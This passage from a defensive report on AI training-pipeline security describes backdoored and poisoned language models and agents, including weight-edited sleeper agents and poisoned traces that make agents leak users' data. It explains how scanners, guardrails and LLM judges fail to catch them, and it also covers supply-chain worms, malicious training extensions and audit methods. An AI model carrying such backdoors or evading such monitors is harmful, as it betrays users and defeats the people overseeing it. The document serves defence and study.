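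A trigger can also be a subject or a situation, with no particular string for a scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered it. They did not use Microsoft's opening marker or range of settings, so this tested the scanner's main assumption but not the full method.

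Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier task, in which an investigator already knows what the backdoor does and wants to find the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on simple backdoors built for testing but failed in more realistic settings.

A broader benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor. A flag alone could still help a company choosing between several base models, because the company can reject a flagged model without knowing exactly what is wrong with it.

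Another approach is to monitor the model's activations while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers predicted almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without any information about the trigger. It warns that the classifiers may not work on other model families, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade them.

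### Backdoors added by editing weights

An attacker who can change a model's files may not need to poison any training data. In November 2026, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) presented Lazarus, a technique from Microsoft researchers that edits *dormant neurons*, parts of a model that rarely become active. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to make a capable agent carry out an attacker's command. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example in which a change of date makes the agent download and run the attacker's code. The agent behaves normally in standard safety tests. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

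The February scanner might not work well on such a model, because the attacker has not trained it on a large set of poisoned examples that it could memorise. But the edit should be easy to find by comparing the model with a trusted copy. In a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, ten neurons account for about 123,000 of the 8 billion weights, or 0.0015%. For a base model that should be unchanged, checking it against the developer's signed hash is enough.

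The company cannot use a hash check to verify that its fine-tuned checkpoint is sound, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights. Microsoft's security team recommends comparing each checkpoint with its base model, weight by weight. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, whereas implanted neurons tend to appear as large changes in a few places. An attacker who expects this comparison may try to make the edits less conspicuous.

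Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could spot suspicious edits when asked to audit the weights. But Pogorelec reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft said no scan can prove a model safe, and that reliable detection requires the original weights. Comparing a model with its original weights does not help if the original developer put the backdoor there.

### Poisoned training for agents

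The accounting company may later want its assistant to run commands and fix bugs by itself. Developers often train such agents on *traces*, records of the steps another agent or a person took to complete a task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on three parts of the supply chain for such agents. They used models with 3 to 8 billion weights and two sets of tasks, one in customer service and the other on websites. The attacks planted backdoors that made an agent leak a user's private information when a trigger appeared.

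| What the attacker controlled | Amount of poison | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Traces from an outside supplier | 2% of traces | Over 80% |
| A tool used while collecting customer-service traces | 5% of traces | 100% |
| Websites visited while collecting web traces | 2.3% of traces | 92% |
| The base model, which the developer then fine-tuned on clean traces | 50% of the traces used to make the base model | Over 90% in customer service; nearly 100% on websites |

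The attacks on tools and websites are especially hard to detect with provenance checks. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, and the agent collecting the traces follows them. The developer's own software then records the malicious action together with the trigger. A signature on these traces would be valid, and the provenance record would correctly show that the developer had collected them.

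Boisvert and colleagues tried several defences:

- **Screening the traces.** Two guardrail models, Llama-Firewall and Granite Guardian, looked for malicious traces before training. They caught poisoned traces no more often than they wrongly flagged clean ones.
- **Guardrails during use.** The same two models then checked the finished agents' actions. They stopped none of the customer-service attacks. For agents poisoned through websites, Llama-Firewall reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 85%, and Granite Guardian did not reduce it.
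- **Monitoring internal activity.** An anomaly detector called Watch the Weights caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks.
- **A language model as judge.** On the web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action with no false alarms. On the customer-service tasks, it caught none and wrongly flagged 89% of harmless actions.

Watch the Weights failed because its examples of normal activity came from different kinds of task, so ordinary airline bookings looked suspicious. The guardrails' problem was that the malicious action was an ordinary call to another program, and only the user's request and the earlier steps could show that it was out of place. The judges' results also varied greatly between models, and the full-size GPT-5 caught only 29% of attacks on the web tasks. Newer models might do better, but developers should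 test a judge on their own agent's tasks before relying on it.

The poisoned agents also completed more ordinary tasks than the models had before fine-tuning. In customer service, their success rate rose from 23% to about 40%. Boisvert and colleagues warn that this improvement could hide the attack. Good test scores are therefore no reason to trust a supplier's data. The poison itself may not have helped, since clean traces would also have taught the models the tasks.

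Coding agents face the same danger. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine. No check on the model is certain to find the backdoor, so the agent's permissions matter a great deal. Microsoft advises giving an agent only the access it needs, running its code in an isolated environment, restricting its outbound connections, and having a person approve risky actions.

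### Miasma and its valid build records

Software packages are in some ways easier to check than weights because people can read the code. But few users do, and many rely on signed records of where a package came from. In June 2026, a worm named Miasma showed that an attack can pass these checks.

The worm spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. When an automated service such as GitHub Actions builds a package, it can attach a signed provenance record that identifies the source repository and the *workflow*, the script that ran the build. SLSA, a widely used security standard, specifies what this record should contain. With *trusted publishing*, npm also accepts new versions directly from an approved workflow, which authenticates with a short-lived token, so the developers have no permanent publishing password for someone to steal.

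On 1 June, attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that the attackers used a compromised GitHub account to add unauthorised code to the company's repositories. According to Snyk, a security firm, the account belonged to an employee, and the new code bypassed review. The code included a workflow that requested an identity token from GitHub and published the infected packages.

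The provenance records were valid because Red Hat's repository had built the packages, but they did not show that an attacker had written the workflow. BoostSecurity, another security firm, found that every trust control had passed. The attackers worked in temporary branches, which are separate copies of the code, so they never triggered the protections on the main branch. npm checked the repository and the workflow, but not whether anyone had reviewed the branch.

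Tenable counted at least 89 infected packages in three waves between 1 and 5 June. The waves also affected the AI voice company Vapi and Microsoft Azure repositories. The records met Build Level 3, the highest build level in the SLSA standard. Tenable traced the attack to a developer's credential that had been in logs of stolen data for seven weeks. Finding and replacing it during that time would have prevented this break-in. Requiring a second person to approve every release, whatever branch it came from, might also have stopped the attackers from publishing.

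A simpler measure protected Red Hat's own website. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, and Red Hat removes these scripts before it puts packages on the site. Red Hat had also not released a new version of the site while the infected packages were available. In a 3 June update, Red Hat said its customers did not need to do anything, although it was still investigating.

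Miasma stole credentials and did not tamper with models. But an attacker can take over a model developer's build system in the same way, and a tampered model released from it would carry a valid signature.

### What pinning, waiting, isolation and signatures stop

Python packages are a more direct route into a training pipeline, since most training code is written in Python. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. Its maintainers traced the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their build process and that attackers had compromised earlier that month. The malicious versions collected passwords and access tokens. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, removed both versions within hours.

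One of the two versions ran its malicious code whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package did the same in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that they stole credentials for Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions. If a training machine had such a package installed, its storage credentials could be stolen before the training code loaded any examples.

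The accounting company has several ways to reduce this risk, and each stops a different kind of attack.

| Precaution | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | An automatic update to a malicious release | A release that was already malicious when the company chose it |
| Delayed updates | Malicious releases that somebody discovers during the wait | Malicious code that stays hidden for longer |
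| Isolated builds | Theft of credentials during installation | Malicious code that remains in the installed software |
| Signatures and provenance records | Changes by someone without access to the publisher's key or build system | Releases from a publisher whose account or build system an attacker controls |

*Pinning* means naming the exact version of each package to install, preferably with its hash. A company that had pinned an older version of LiteLLM would not have received the malicious versions. Pins must also cover the packages that other packages install as dependencies, because a team may be using LiteLLM without having chosen it. The installation software must also enforce the pin. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw disclosed in September 2026 in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents requested a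 plugin by the hash of its reviewed version but never checked that the code they received matched.

Waiting before installing an update gives other people time to find problems in it. Truesec's *Compromised @redhat-Cloud-Services Npm Packages Distribute Credential-Stealing Worm* recommends an automatic check that rejects any package version less than 48 hours old. That check would have kept out both LiteLLM releases, but not the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, which went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the company needs a way to make exceptions. CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the Ray flaw, and a two-day wait would have used up most of that time.

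In an isolated build, the company installs its packages on a temporary machine that has no credentials and can connect only to an approved package store. Malware that runs during installation therefore has no credentials to steal and nowhere to send data. The company then copies the finished software image to the cluster, where any malicious code still inside will run with the workers' permissions. The outbound firewall may stop that code from sending out credentials, but the code could still interfere with training.

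## How can a team tell whether the training run itself was altered?

Suppose the accounting company has checked the signatures on its dataset, base model and software packages, and signs each checkpoint as soon as the run saves it. It then knows what went into the run and can detect later changes to the checkpoints, but these measures don't cover the training calculation itself. If something on a worker alters the weights during the run, the company will sign the altered weights.

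A hash cannot reveal that a training run was altered, because nobody knows the correct weights before the run produces them. The run also depends on several layers that the company did not build. These include a library such as PyTorch, any extensions it loads from other developers, and, below those, the operating system, GPU driver, firmware and chips. Someone who controls any of these layers may be able to change the model without touching a file that the company checks.

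### A malicious extension in the training software

Training software accepts extensions because it has to run on many kinds of chip. An extension might rearrange the calculation to run faster on a particular GPU. It works directly on the numbers in memory, which may include gradients and weights, because copying them would be slow.

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests what a malicious extension could do with this access. It uses AiSPY, an extension the researchers built for ONNX Runtime, a program for training and running models. An accomplice places one specially marked picture in the training data. The extension recognises it and increases the picture's influence on the model. The table shows how often the finished image classifiers gave the attacker's label to pictures containing the trigger, either a white square or a slight warping of the picture.

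| Dataset | One poisoned picture, no extension (square / warping) | One poisoned picture, with the extension (square / warping) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% / 3.2% | 97.2% / 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 94.7% / 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% / 1.2% | 92.9% / 92.0% |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of over 97% for all three datasets, but the detailed results support that figure only for CIFAR-10. Even so, the extension turned an almost useless poisoning attempt into one that nearly always worked. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 2%.

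The usual checks found nothing. Two filters for poisoned data missed the single picture every time, though they had caught 72% to 98% of the poison when it made up 2.5% of a dataset. Five malware scanners did not flag the extension. Rahaman and colleagues note that no public scanning rule they surveyed describes this kind of malware, so the scanners had nothing to match it against. The exported model also had the same file size and number of operations as a clean one.

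In a second attack, on language models, the extension hid the run's secret training settings in the finished weights. It changed no weight by more than half a millionth, and the models performed as well as before.

The attacks need a good deal of access. The victim has to install the malicious extension, perhaps because its name resembles that of a genuine package, and the backdoor also requires the accomplice's marked picture. The extension then runs with an ordinary user's permissions, but what it can reach depends on the framework:

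- In ONNX Runtime's training mode, it can read and change gradients just before the software updates the weights.
- In PyTorch, code running inside the training program can do much the same, but only through *hooks*, documented points where the library lets other code step in.
- In TensorRT, which runs finished models, an extension receives only the inputs to its own operation.

The researchers demonstrated this in a laboratory, installing the extension on their own machines. They tested the backdoor on image classifiers, not language models, so it is unclear how well it would work on a coding assistant.

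### Firmware and memory

Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware security products, published a report on 29 October 2026 about tampering below the level of the training library. According to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), the report concerns a gap between the files an operator has verified and the copy of the model in memory. A component with enough privileges can change that copy after all the usual checks have finished. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes a warning relevant to the accounting company that a small change could make a model more likely to choose an unsafe software library or write a particular insecure pattern of code.

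*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two attacks that Eclypsium demonstrated. In one, remote changes to a model's weights raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said the time needed was under a minute.

Eclypsium has a commercial reason to stress this danger. However, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), its own announcement, names NVIDIA as a partner in the work, and two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Both demonstrations involved finished models answering questions. During training, an attacker with the same access could change the weights shortly before the run saved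 a checkpoint, but the demonstrations do not show how well that would work.

An intruder could get in through the *baseboard management controller*, a small processor that lets administrators control a server remotely, even when the server is switched off. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of such controllers and built nine working exploits for them. The training machine's operating system may have no record of what an intruder does on the controller.

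Memory chips give attackers another route. In an effect called *Rowhammer*, very frequent access to one row of memory flips bits in a neighbouring row. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used this to give an ordinary program control over a GPU's whole memory. By changing a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, they cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. The library's file on disk did not change, so hashing it would not have detected the attack.

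Lin and colleagues attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with error correction switched off. Error correction uses extra memory to detect and repair flipped bits. It can slow this kind of GPU by up to 10%, and two cloud providers rented out such GPUs with it off by default. Nobody had demonstrated the effect on the high-bandwidth memory in data-centre GPUs, but an operator should still leave error correction on.

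### Attestation, step by step

A company that rents machines cannot inspect their firmware directly, but it can ask the hardware for evidence. *Confidential computing* runs a virtual machine in memory that the processor encrypts, so that the provider's staff and host software cannot read or alter it. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection to the GPU. Attestation lets the customer check that the protection is on before sending any data:

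1. **The manufacturer gives each chip an identity.** The chip contains a unique private key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains.
2. **The hardware measures what starts.** To measure a piece of software is to compute its hash. The processor measures the software that the virtual machine starts with. The GPU measures its own startup code and firmware, and records whether confidential mode is on (*PAL\*M* (2026) describes this for NVIDIA's H100).
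3. **The customer sends a random number.** The chips must include it in their reports, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old report from a healthy machine.
4. **The processor and the GPU each sign a report.** It contains the measurements and the random number.
5. **The customer checks the reports.** Its software, called the verifier, follows the certificates back to Intel and NVIDIA, for example, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
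6. **The customer releases its secrets.** If everything matches, it can send the key that decrypts the training data.

The verifier learns that a genuine processor and GPU started with particular software, firmware and settings, but not whether that software is harmless or what the machine did afterwards.

*EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attesting a protected virtual machine and an H200 GPU together takes about 1.2 seconds, so the accounting company could easily repeat the check before every job.

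### The cost of running in confidential mode

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each job with the protection on and off, using the same disks, software and GPUs.

| Training job | Time per step, protection off | Time per step, protection on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
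| 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Model of about 43 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The extra time comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, while the arithmetic runs at almost full speed. The slowdown is much smaller when running finished models, about 1% to 3% with well-chosen settings. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in reporting low figures.

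The slowdown could be considerably larger for the accounting company, which uses eight machines, though Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several machines. On the hardware they tested, confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so gradients travelling to another machine must pass through encrypted buffers in main memory. In one test, copies from main memory to a GPU ran at 3.5 gigabytes per second with confidential mode on and 51.6 with it off. They expect a newer standard, which brings network cards inside the protected area, to remove the need for these buffers once hardware supports it.

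The protection also depends on the GPU generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs. The H100's successor encrypts both.

### Forged reports and physical access

Attestation is trustworthy only if the private keys in the chips stay secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they recorded the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted private keys that Intel processors use for attestation. Someone with such a key can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also used the attack to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

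The attack requires physical access to a server, and the designers of these systems usually exclude such attacks from their guarantees. *PAL\*M*, for example, excludes devices that intercept memory traffic and GPU swapping. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) finds a similar exclusion for sophisticated physical attacks in NVIDIA's design. This matters little to a customer worried about remote intruders, but one worried about the provider's own technicians still has to trust the provider's locks, staff checks and building entry records.

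### Approved software can still be malicious

Even a perfect attestation system would not have stopped AiSPY. Suppose an engineer at the accounting company adds a malicious extension to the job's software image because it is advertised as speeding up training. The company approves the image and adds its hash to the list. When the job starts, the hardware measures that image, the reports match, and the verifier releases the data. The extension then runs inside the protected area with access to the gradients. Encryption keeps the provider out but does not separate the extension from the rest of the training program.

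If the job instead downloads the extension after the machine has started, the startup measurement does not include it. The company can prevent this by installing everything in the image beforehand and blocking later downloads. The company would then know exactly which code ran. That would help an investigator, but somebody would still have to examine the code.

Confidential mode can make monitoring harder because it switches off detailed GPU profiling to prevent leaks of protected data. A company may have to choose between hiding its work from the provider and closely measuring what its GPUs do.

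Rahaman and colleagues recommend disabling extension interfaces that a job does not need. They also propose a trusted layer that limits which numbers each extension can read or change. But legitimate extensions need different kinds of access on different hardware. Many also perform the same operations as the malicious one, so strict limits could break useful software or slow it down.

### Comparing GPU programs with known-good runs

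*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of tampering in how a GPU program behaves. It first records measurements such as timing, instruction counts and memory use while the program runs in a secure setting. During later runs, it compares measurements with this known-good record. Small marker programs show where each part of the calculation starts and ends, so the system can check each part separately and a delay in one does not misalign the whole comparison.

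They tested the software version on two NVIDIA GPUs against four kinds of attack: writing past the end of a memory area, redirecting a machine-learning program, Rowhammer, and slowing down another user's work. Its best result, under controlled conditions, was catching every attack with no false alarms. Existing counters sample too rarely to capture very short events, and profiling slows the program. Almusaddar and colleagues therefore designed a hardware version, which increased running time by 4.6% on average. NVIDIA or another manufacturer would have to build it into a chip before the accounting company could use it.

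ShadowScope addresses attacks from within the GPU. It assumes that the program on the main processor is intact and that nobody has tampered with the counters. AiSPY breaks the first assumption because it runs as part of the training program. If the team recorded its known-good trace with the extension already installed, later runs would match it. Confidential mode also disables the kind of profiling that ShadowScope's software version uses.

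Coarser measurements do not help much either. Rahaman and colleagues tested a detector that used summaries of each layer's timing and activations, and it did no better than guessing. They suggest looking for extra energy use or data transfers, but have not shown that this works reliably.

### Checking a plugin before it loads

Another approach is to set limits on what an extension can do before it runs. *NCCLbpf* (Zheng, 2026) applies this to plugins for NCCL, the NVIDIA library that GPUs commonly use to combine gradients. These plugins decide, for example, how data is routed between GPUs. They normally run with the same permissions as the training program, so a faulty one can crash the job or corrupt its memory.

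NCCLbpf requires developers to write plugins as eBPF programs, small programs that many intrusion sensors also use. Before a plugin loads, a checker confirms that it will finish, stays within its permitted memory and calls only approved functions. In Zheng's tests, the checker accepted all seven safe programs and rejected all seven unsafe ones. Each plugin decision took 80 to 130 nanoseconds longer than with an unchecked plugin, which is negligible next to the time it takes to combine a large set of gradients.

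However, the checker also accepted a plugin that deliberately used only one communication channel and cut the speed by 87% to 95%, because the plugin broke no memory rule. Zheng designed the system for plugins written by the cluster's own operators, not by strangers.

The restriction works because a plugin that chooses a route needs only a few facts, such as the message size, can change only a few settings, and has no need to alter gradients. But an extension that speeds up the training calculation has to work on the gradients and weights, so a similar checker could not simply block its access to them.

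### Repeating part of a run

A more direct test is to repeat some of the training and see whether it gives the same weights. The method divides a run into *segments*, each lasting from one checkpoint to the next. For every checkpoint, the team records its hash, along with the order of the training examples, the settings and the starting values for any random choices. It also has to save the optimizer's state, because the next step depends on it. An auditor then

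1. chooses segments at random, after the hashes are in a log that nobody can quietly change;
2. loads the checkpoint at the start of a chosen segment on a separate machine;
3. repeats the training steps with the recorded examples and settings;
4. compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint at the end of the segment.

The auditor must also confirm that every segment begins with exactly the weights and optimizer state the previous one ended with. Otherwise an attacker could alter a checkpoint between two segments, and both segments would still pass.

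The separate machine also needs different software. If it loads the same malicious extension, it may make the same changes, and its results may match the original run perfectly. Rahaman and colleagues therefore suggest repeating sampled steps on an independent *backend*, the part of the software that carries out the calculations.

But the usual rounding differences between machines carry over from one step to the next, so the two sets of weights drift further apart the longer the segment lasts. The auditor has to allow for this drift. AiSPY's hidden training settings, which moved each weight by no more than half a millionth, could easily fall within the allowance.

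Shorter segments reduce the drift but require more storage. For a model with 8 billion weights, a checkpoint with the optimizer's state takes up roughly 100 gigabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill about a petabyte. The team can save space by keeping a hash for every segment and a full checkpoint only occasionally, but the auditor must then repeat more training to reach the chosen segment.

Some systems remove the drift altogether. Verde makes every GPU add numbers in the same order, which is much slower. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh instead had the trainer calculate with extra precision, round the results, and record how it rounded the borderline cases. An auditor with a different type of GPU could follow the record and get exactly the same weights. They showed this on models with up to 117 million weights,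 far smaller than most current language models.

### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

If the company buys fine-tuning as a service, the provider has to supply the records, and a dishonest provider might invent them. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard form for such records, mainly so that developers could prove they had trained a model and not stolen it. The developer hands over checkpoints, the examples used between them and the training settings. The auditor reruns the segments where the weights changed most, on the theory that a forged record would have to include a suspiciously large change somewhere.

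In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang and colleagues forged such records with less work than real training takes, and the forgeries passed the check. Checking only the largest changes would also be unlikely to catch AiSPY, which kept its altered gradients within the normal range.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a more ambitious goal, called *proof-of-training-data*: the developer must show that a certain dataset, and no other, produced the model. One of the paper's tests uses the fact that a model temporarily does slightly better on examples it has just seen. If the developer claims to have used a batch shortly before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should show this advantage on the batch. A forger who never trained on those examples would find the pattern hard to imitate. The paper's methods caught all the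 attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

This test is good at detecting large false claims about a dataset, but it can miss small additions. If a provider used all 5,000 of the accounting company's examples and secretly added 50 of its own, the 5,000 would still show the expected advantage. To find the other 50, an auditor would have to repeat a training segment that included some of them and notice that the weights did not match.

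### The odds of finding a small change

How many segments an auditor must repeat depends on how much of the run the attacker changed. If a share *a* of the segments is altered and the auditor checks *n* at random, the chance of checking at least one altered segment is about

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are altered, 300 checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. If only one segment in 10,000 is altered, the chance falls to 3%. The table gives the chances for a run of 10,000 segments, assuming the auditor never checks the same segment twice.

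| Segments altered | Chance that 300 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 3% | 9,500 |

Checking 300 segments adds 3% to the computation, which many teams could manage. If only one segment was altered, the auditor would have to repeat 95% of the run to be 95% sure of finding it.

These figures also hold only if the auditor recognises every altered segment it repeats. If rounding differences hide half of them, the 95% in the first row falls to about 78%. A tighter tolerance would hide fewer altered segments but cause more false alarms. If checks wrongly rejected 0.5% of honest segments, 300 checks would produce one or two false alarms. Silent hardware errors might cause some of the mismatches.

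Repeating a random sample of training segments would catch AiSPY's backdoor more easily than its hidden training settings. The backdoor reused the poisoned picture in about 200 later batches, so an auditor has many chances to select an altered step. The extension hid the training settings in one operation at the end of the run, which a random sample would probably miss. The auditor can improve the chance of detection by always repeating the final segment and any segment in which the loss jumped or a machine restarted.

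For a short fine-tuning job, such as a 20-hour run, the accounting company could repeat every hourly segment instead of a sample, using another provider's machines and separately built software. This would double the computing bill, but it would expose any change larger than the rounding tolerance, unless the same tampering affected both runs.

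## How are the controls combined, and what happens after an alarm?

Even repeating the accounting company's whole fine-tuning run on other machines would not reveal the data vendor's 50 bad examples, because both runs would use them and produce matching weights. No control covers the whole pipeline, so the company needs several, and it makes sense to start with those that prevent the most harm for the least money.

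### Which controls to add first

The costs below are rough estimates for a job on eight rented machines. *Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access it needs.

| Order | Control | Main cost | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed networks and a login for every service | A few days of setup | Keeps strangers from submitting jobs or opening files |
| 2 | Least privilege and two-person approval | Some minutes for each change | Limits what one account or employee can alter |
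| 3 | Signed data, code and checkpoints | Little computing, but careful handling of keys | Reveals changes made after approval |
| 4 | Screening of data and models | Hours of reading, even for a small dataset | May find material that was bad on arrival |
| 5 | Telemetry and anomaly detection | Staff time spent on false alarms | Reveals misuse of the machines |
| 6 | Audits, including repeated training | Up to the price of a second run, plus specialists | May find tampering that everything else missed |

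The first three rarely require anyone to interpret a score. A login succeeds or fails, and a hash matches or doesn't.

In an outline of security controls for AI, NIST (2026) suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity that can access only particular datasets, model files and machines. At the accounting company, the cleaning scripts' account could write to the cleaned dataset, while the training job's account could only read it. An intruder who stole the training job's token could not use it to alter the data.

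Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person's approval to change a dataset, update a data filter or release a model. Filters need this protection because an attacker who can weaken one doesn't have to disguise the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest *canary testing*, or planting known bad examples to see whether the filter still catches them. A filter that normally catches 90% of such examples would miss six or more out of 20 only about 1% of the time, so a result that bad is a reason to look for tampering. The company must remove any canaries that get through before it starts training.

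Other developers might need a different order. A developer that trains on millions of web pages written by strangers has to spend more of its budget on screening. Every developer should turn on logging at the start, even if nobody has time to analyse the logs yet, because investigators can't recover events that weren't logged.

Audits come last because they are expensive, but they depend on files the company must keep from the start. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. The auditors who found it had the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only question the model did not find it.

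### Layers that miss the same attack

If three controls each miss 20% of attacks, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three when their misses are unrelated, but the second and third controls add no protection when all three miss the same attacks. The benefit of adding a control therefore depends on which attacks the attacker uses.

If an attacker plants poison in public data, screening is the first control that could catch it, because the firewall, login and signature check all let through a poisoned web page that the company chose to download. Adding a second filter may not help much. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also calculate that a filter catching 99.9% of poison would force an attacker to supply about 287 million poisoned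 tokens, which is only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token dataset. Limits on what the finished assistant may do are more likely to help, since they don't depend on recognising the poison.

Someone who forges a supplier's model or software must first get past the signature check. Signature checks, hashes and provenance records don't protect against a dishonest supplier or an attacker who controls the supplier's build system, as with the Miasma worm. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's work. The accounting company could have another developer's model review the code its assistant writes, though this would help less if both models had learned from the same poisoned web pages.

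Access rules should be the first control to stop an intruder with stolen credentials, but one theft can defeat several of them because network rules, logins and storage permissions all rely on identifying the sender correctly. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, a data scientist's notebook contained the credentials for the server that tracked the organisation's models, so anyone who got into the notebook could get into the server. In another, an attacker with write access to the storage and only read access to the registry could replace a registered model. Locking the registry would add little protection there unless each entry included the file's hash. Signatures provide a separate layer only if the intruder can't reach the signing key with the same credentials.

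Two-person approval is the first control to act against an insider. Signatures, provenance records and anomaly detection can all miss an insider, whose key is valid and whose habits are part of the normal record. A second reviewer may also approve examples that look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing the filters among teams so that fewer people know how to evade all of them, but they acknowledge that this slows work and concentrates knowledge among a few people. Approval rules have to apply to senior managers as well, because if the head of engineering can waive the second approval, one person can still change the dataset.

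### From the alarm to the last trusted checkpoint

Suppose the company's 20-hour run starts at 9:00 and reads examples from the storage bucket as it goes. At 15:40 the company gets an alert that someone at an unfamiliar address used the cleaning scripts' token to write to the dataset at 11:20.

The company should first preserve the evidence. An engineer copies the login and storage logs, the job request, the altered file, all the checkpoints and, if possible, the machines' memory to an account that the intruder cannot reach. Rented machines usually lose the data in memory and on local disks when the customer gives them back, so shutting them down too early can destroy the best evidence. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts partly for this purpose. It also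 requires them to write, test and maintain plans for handling incidents and recovering from them.

While the copying goes on, another engineer cancels the stolen token, cuts the machines' outside connections, pauses the job and blocks the registry from releasing any of its checkpoints. If the alarm proves false, the job can resume from the 15:00 checkpoint, with only 40 minutes lost, or about 43 GPU-hours. The operator of a much larger run, where a pause would waste more computing time, might isolate the suspicious machine first and let a person decide about the rest.

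The company then looks for the last checkpoint it can trust. The hourly checkpoints from 12:00 to 15:00 are suspect because they came after the intruder's edit. The 11:00 checkpoint looks sound, but the break-in may have happened before the event that set off the alarm. If the logs show that the same intruder logged in two days earlier, the company must also check whether the intruder changed the training code, the base model or the machines before the run began. In the Hugging Face break-in, four days passed between the first recorded activity and the cut-off.

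For this job, the simplest choice is to start again on clean machines, since resuming from 11:00 would save only two hours. The decision is much harder after months of training, and resuming from an earlier checkpoint may be impossible if the team has deleted its older ones. A system that kept only the latest three checkpoints would have none from before 13:00. ETSI recommends ensuring that a known good state can be restored, which for a training run means keeping some old checkpoints inaccessible to the accounts that write new ones.

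### Tracing the data and the model's descendants

ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so its standard requires them to record where such data came from and how they used it. The standard recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection.

Once the company has identified the bad examples, it follows its records forward to every run that read them and every model those runs produced. It also has to find the models' descendants:

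- later versions that engineers fine-tuned from an affected checkpoint;
- other models that learned from answers the affected model wrote;
- software containing code that the assistant suggested.

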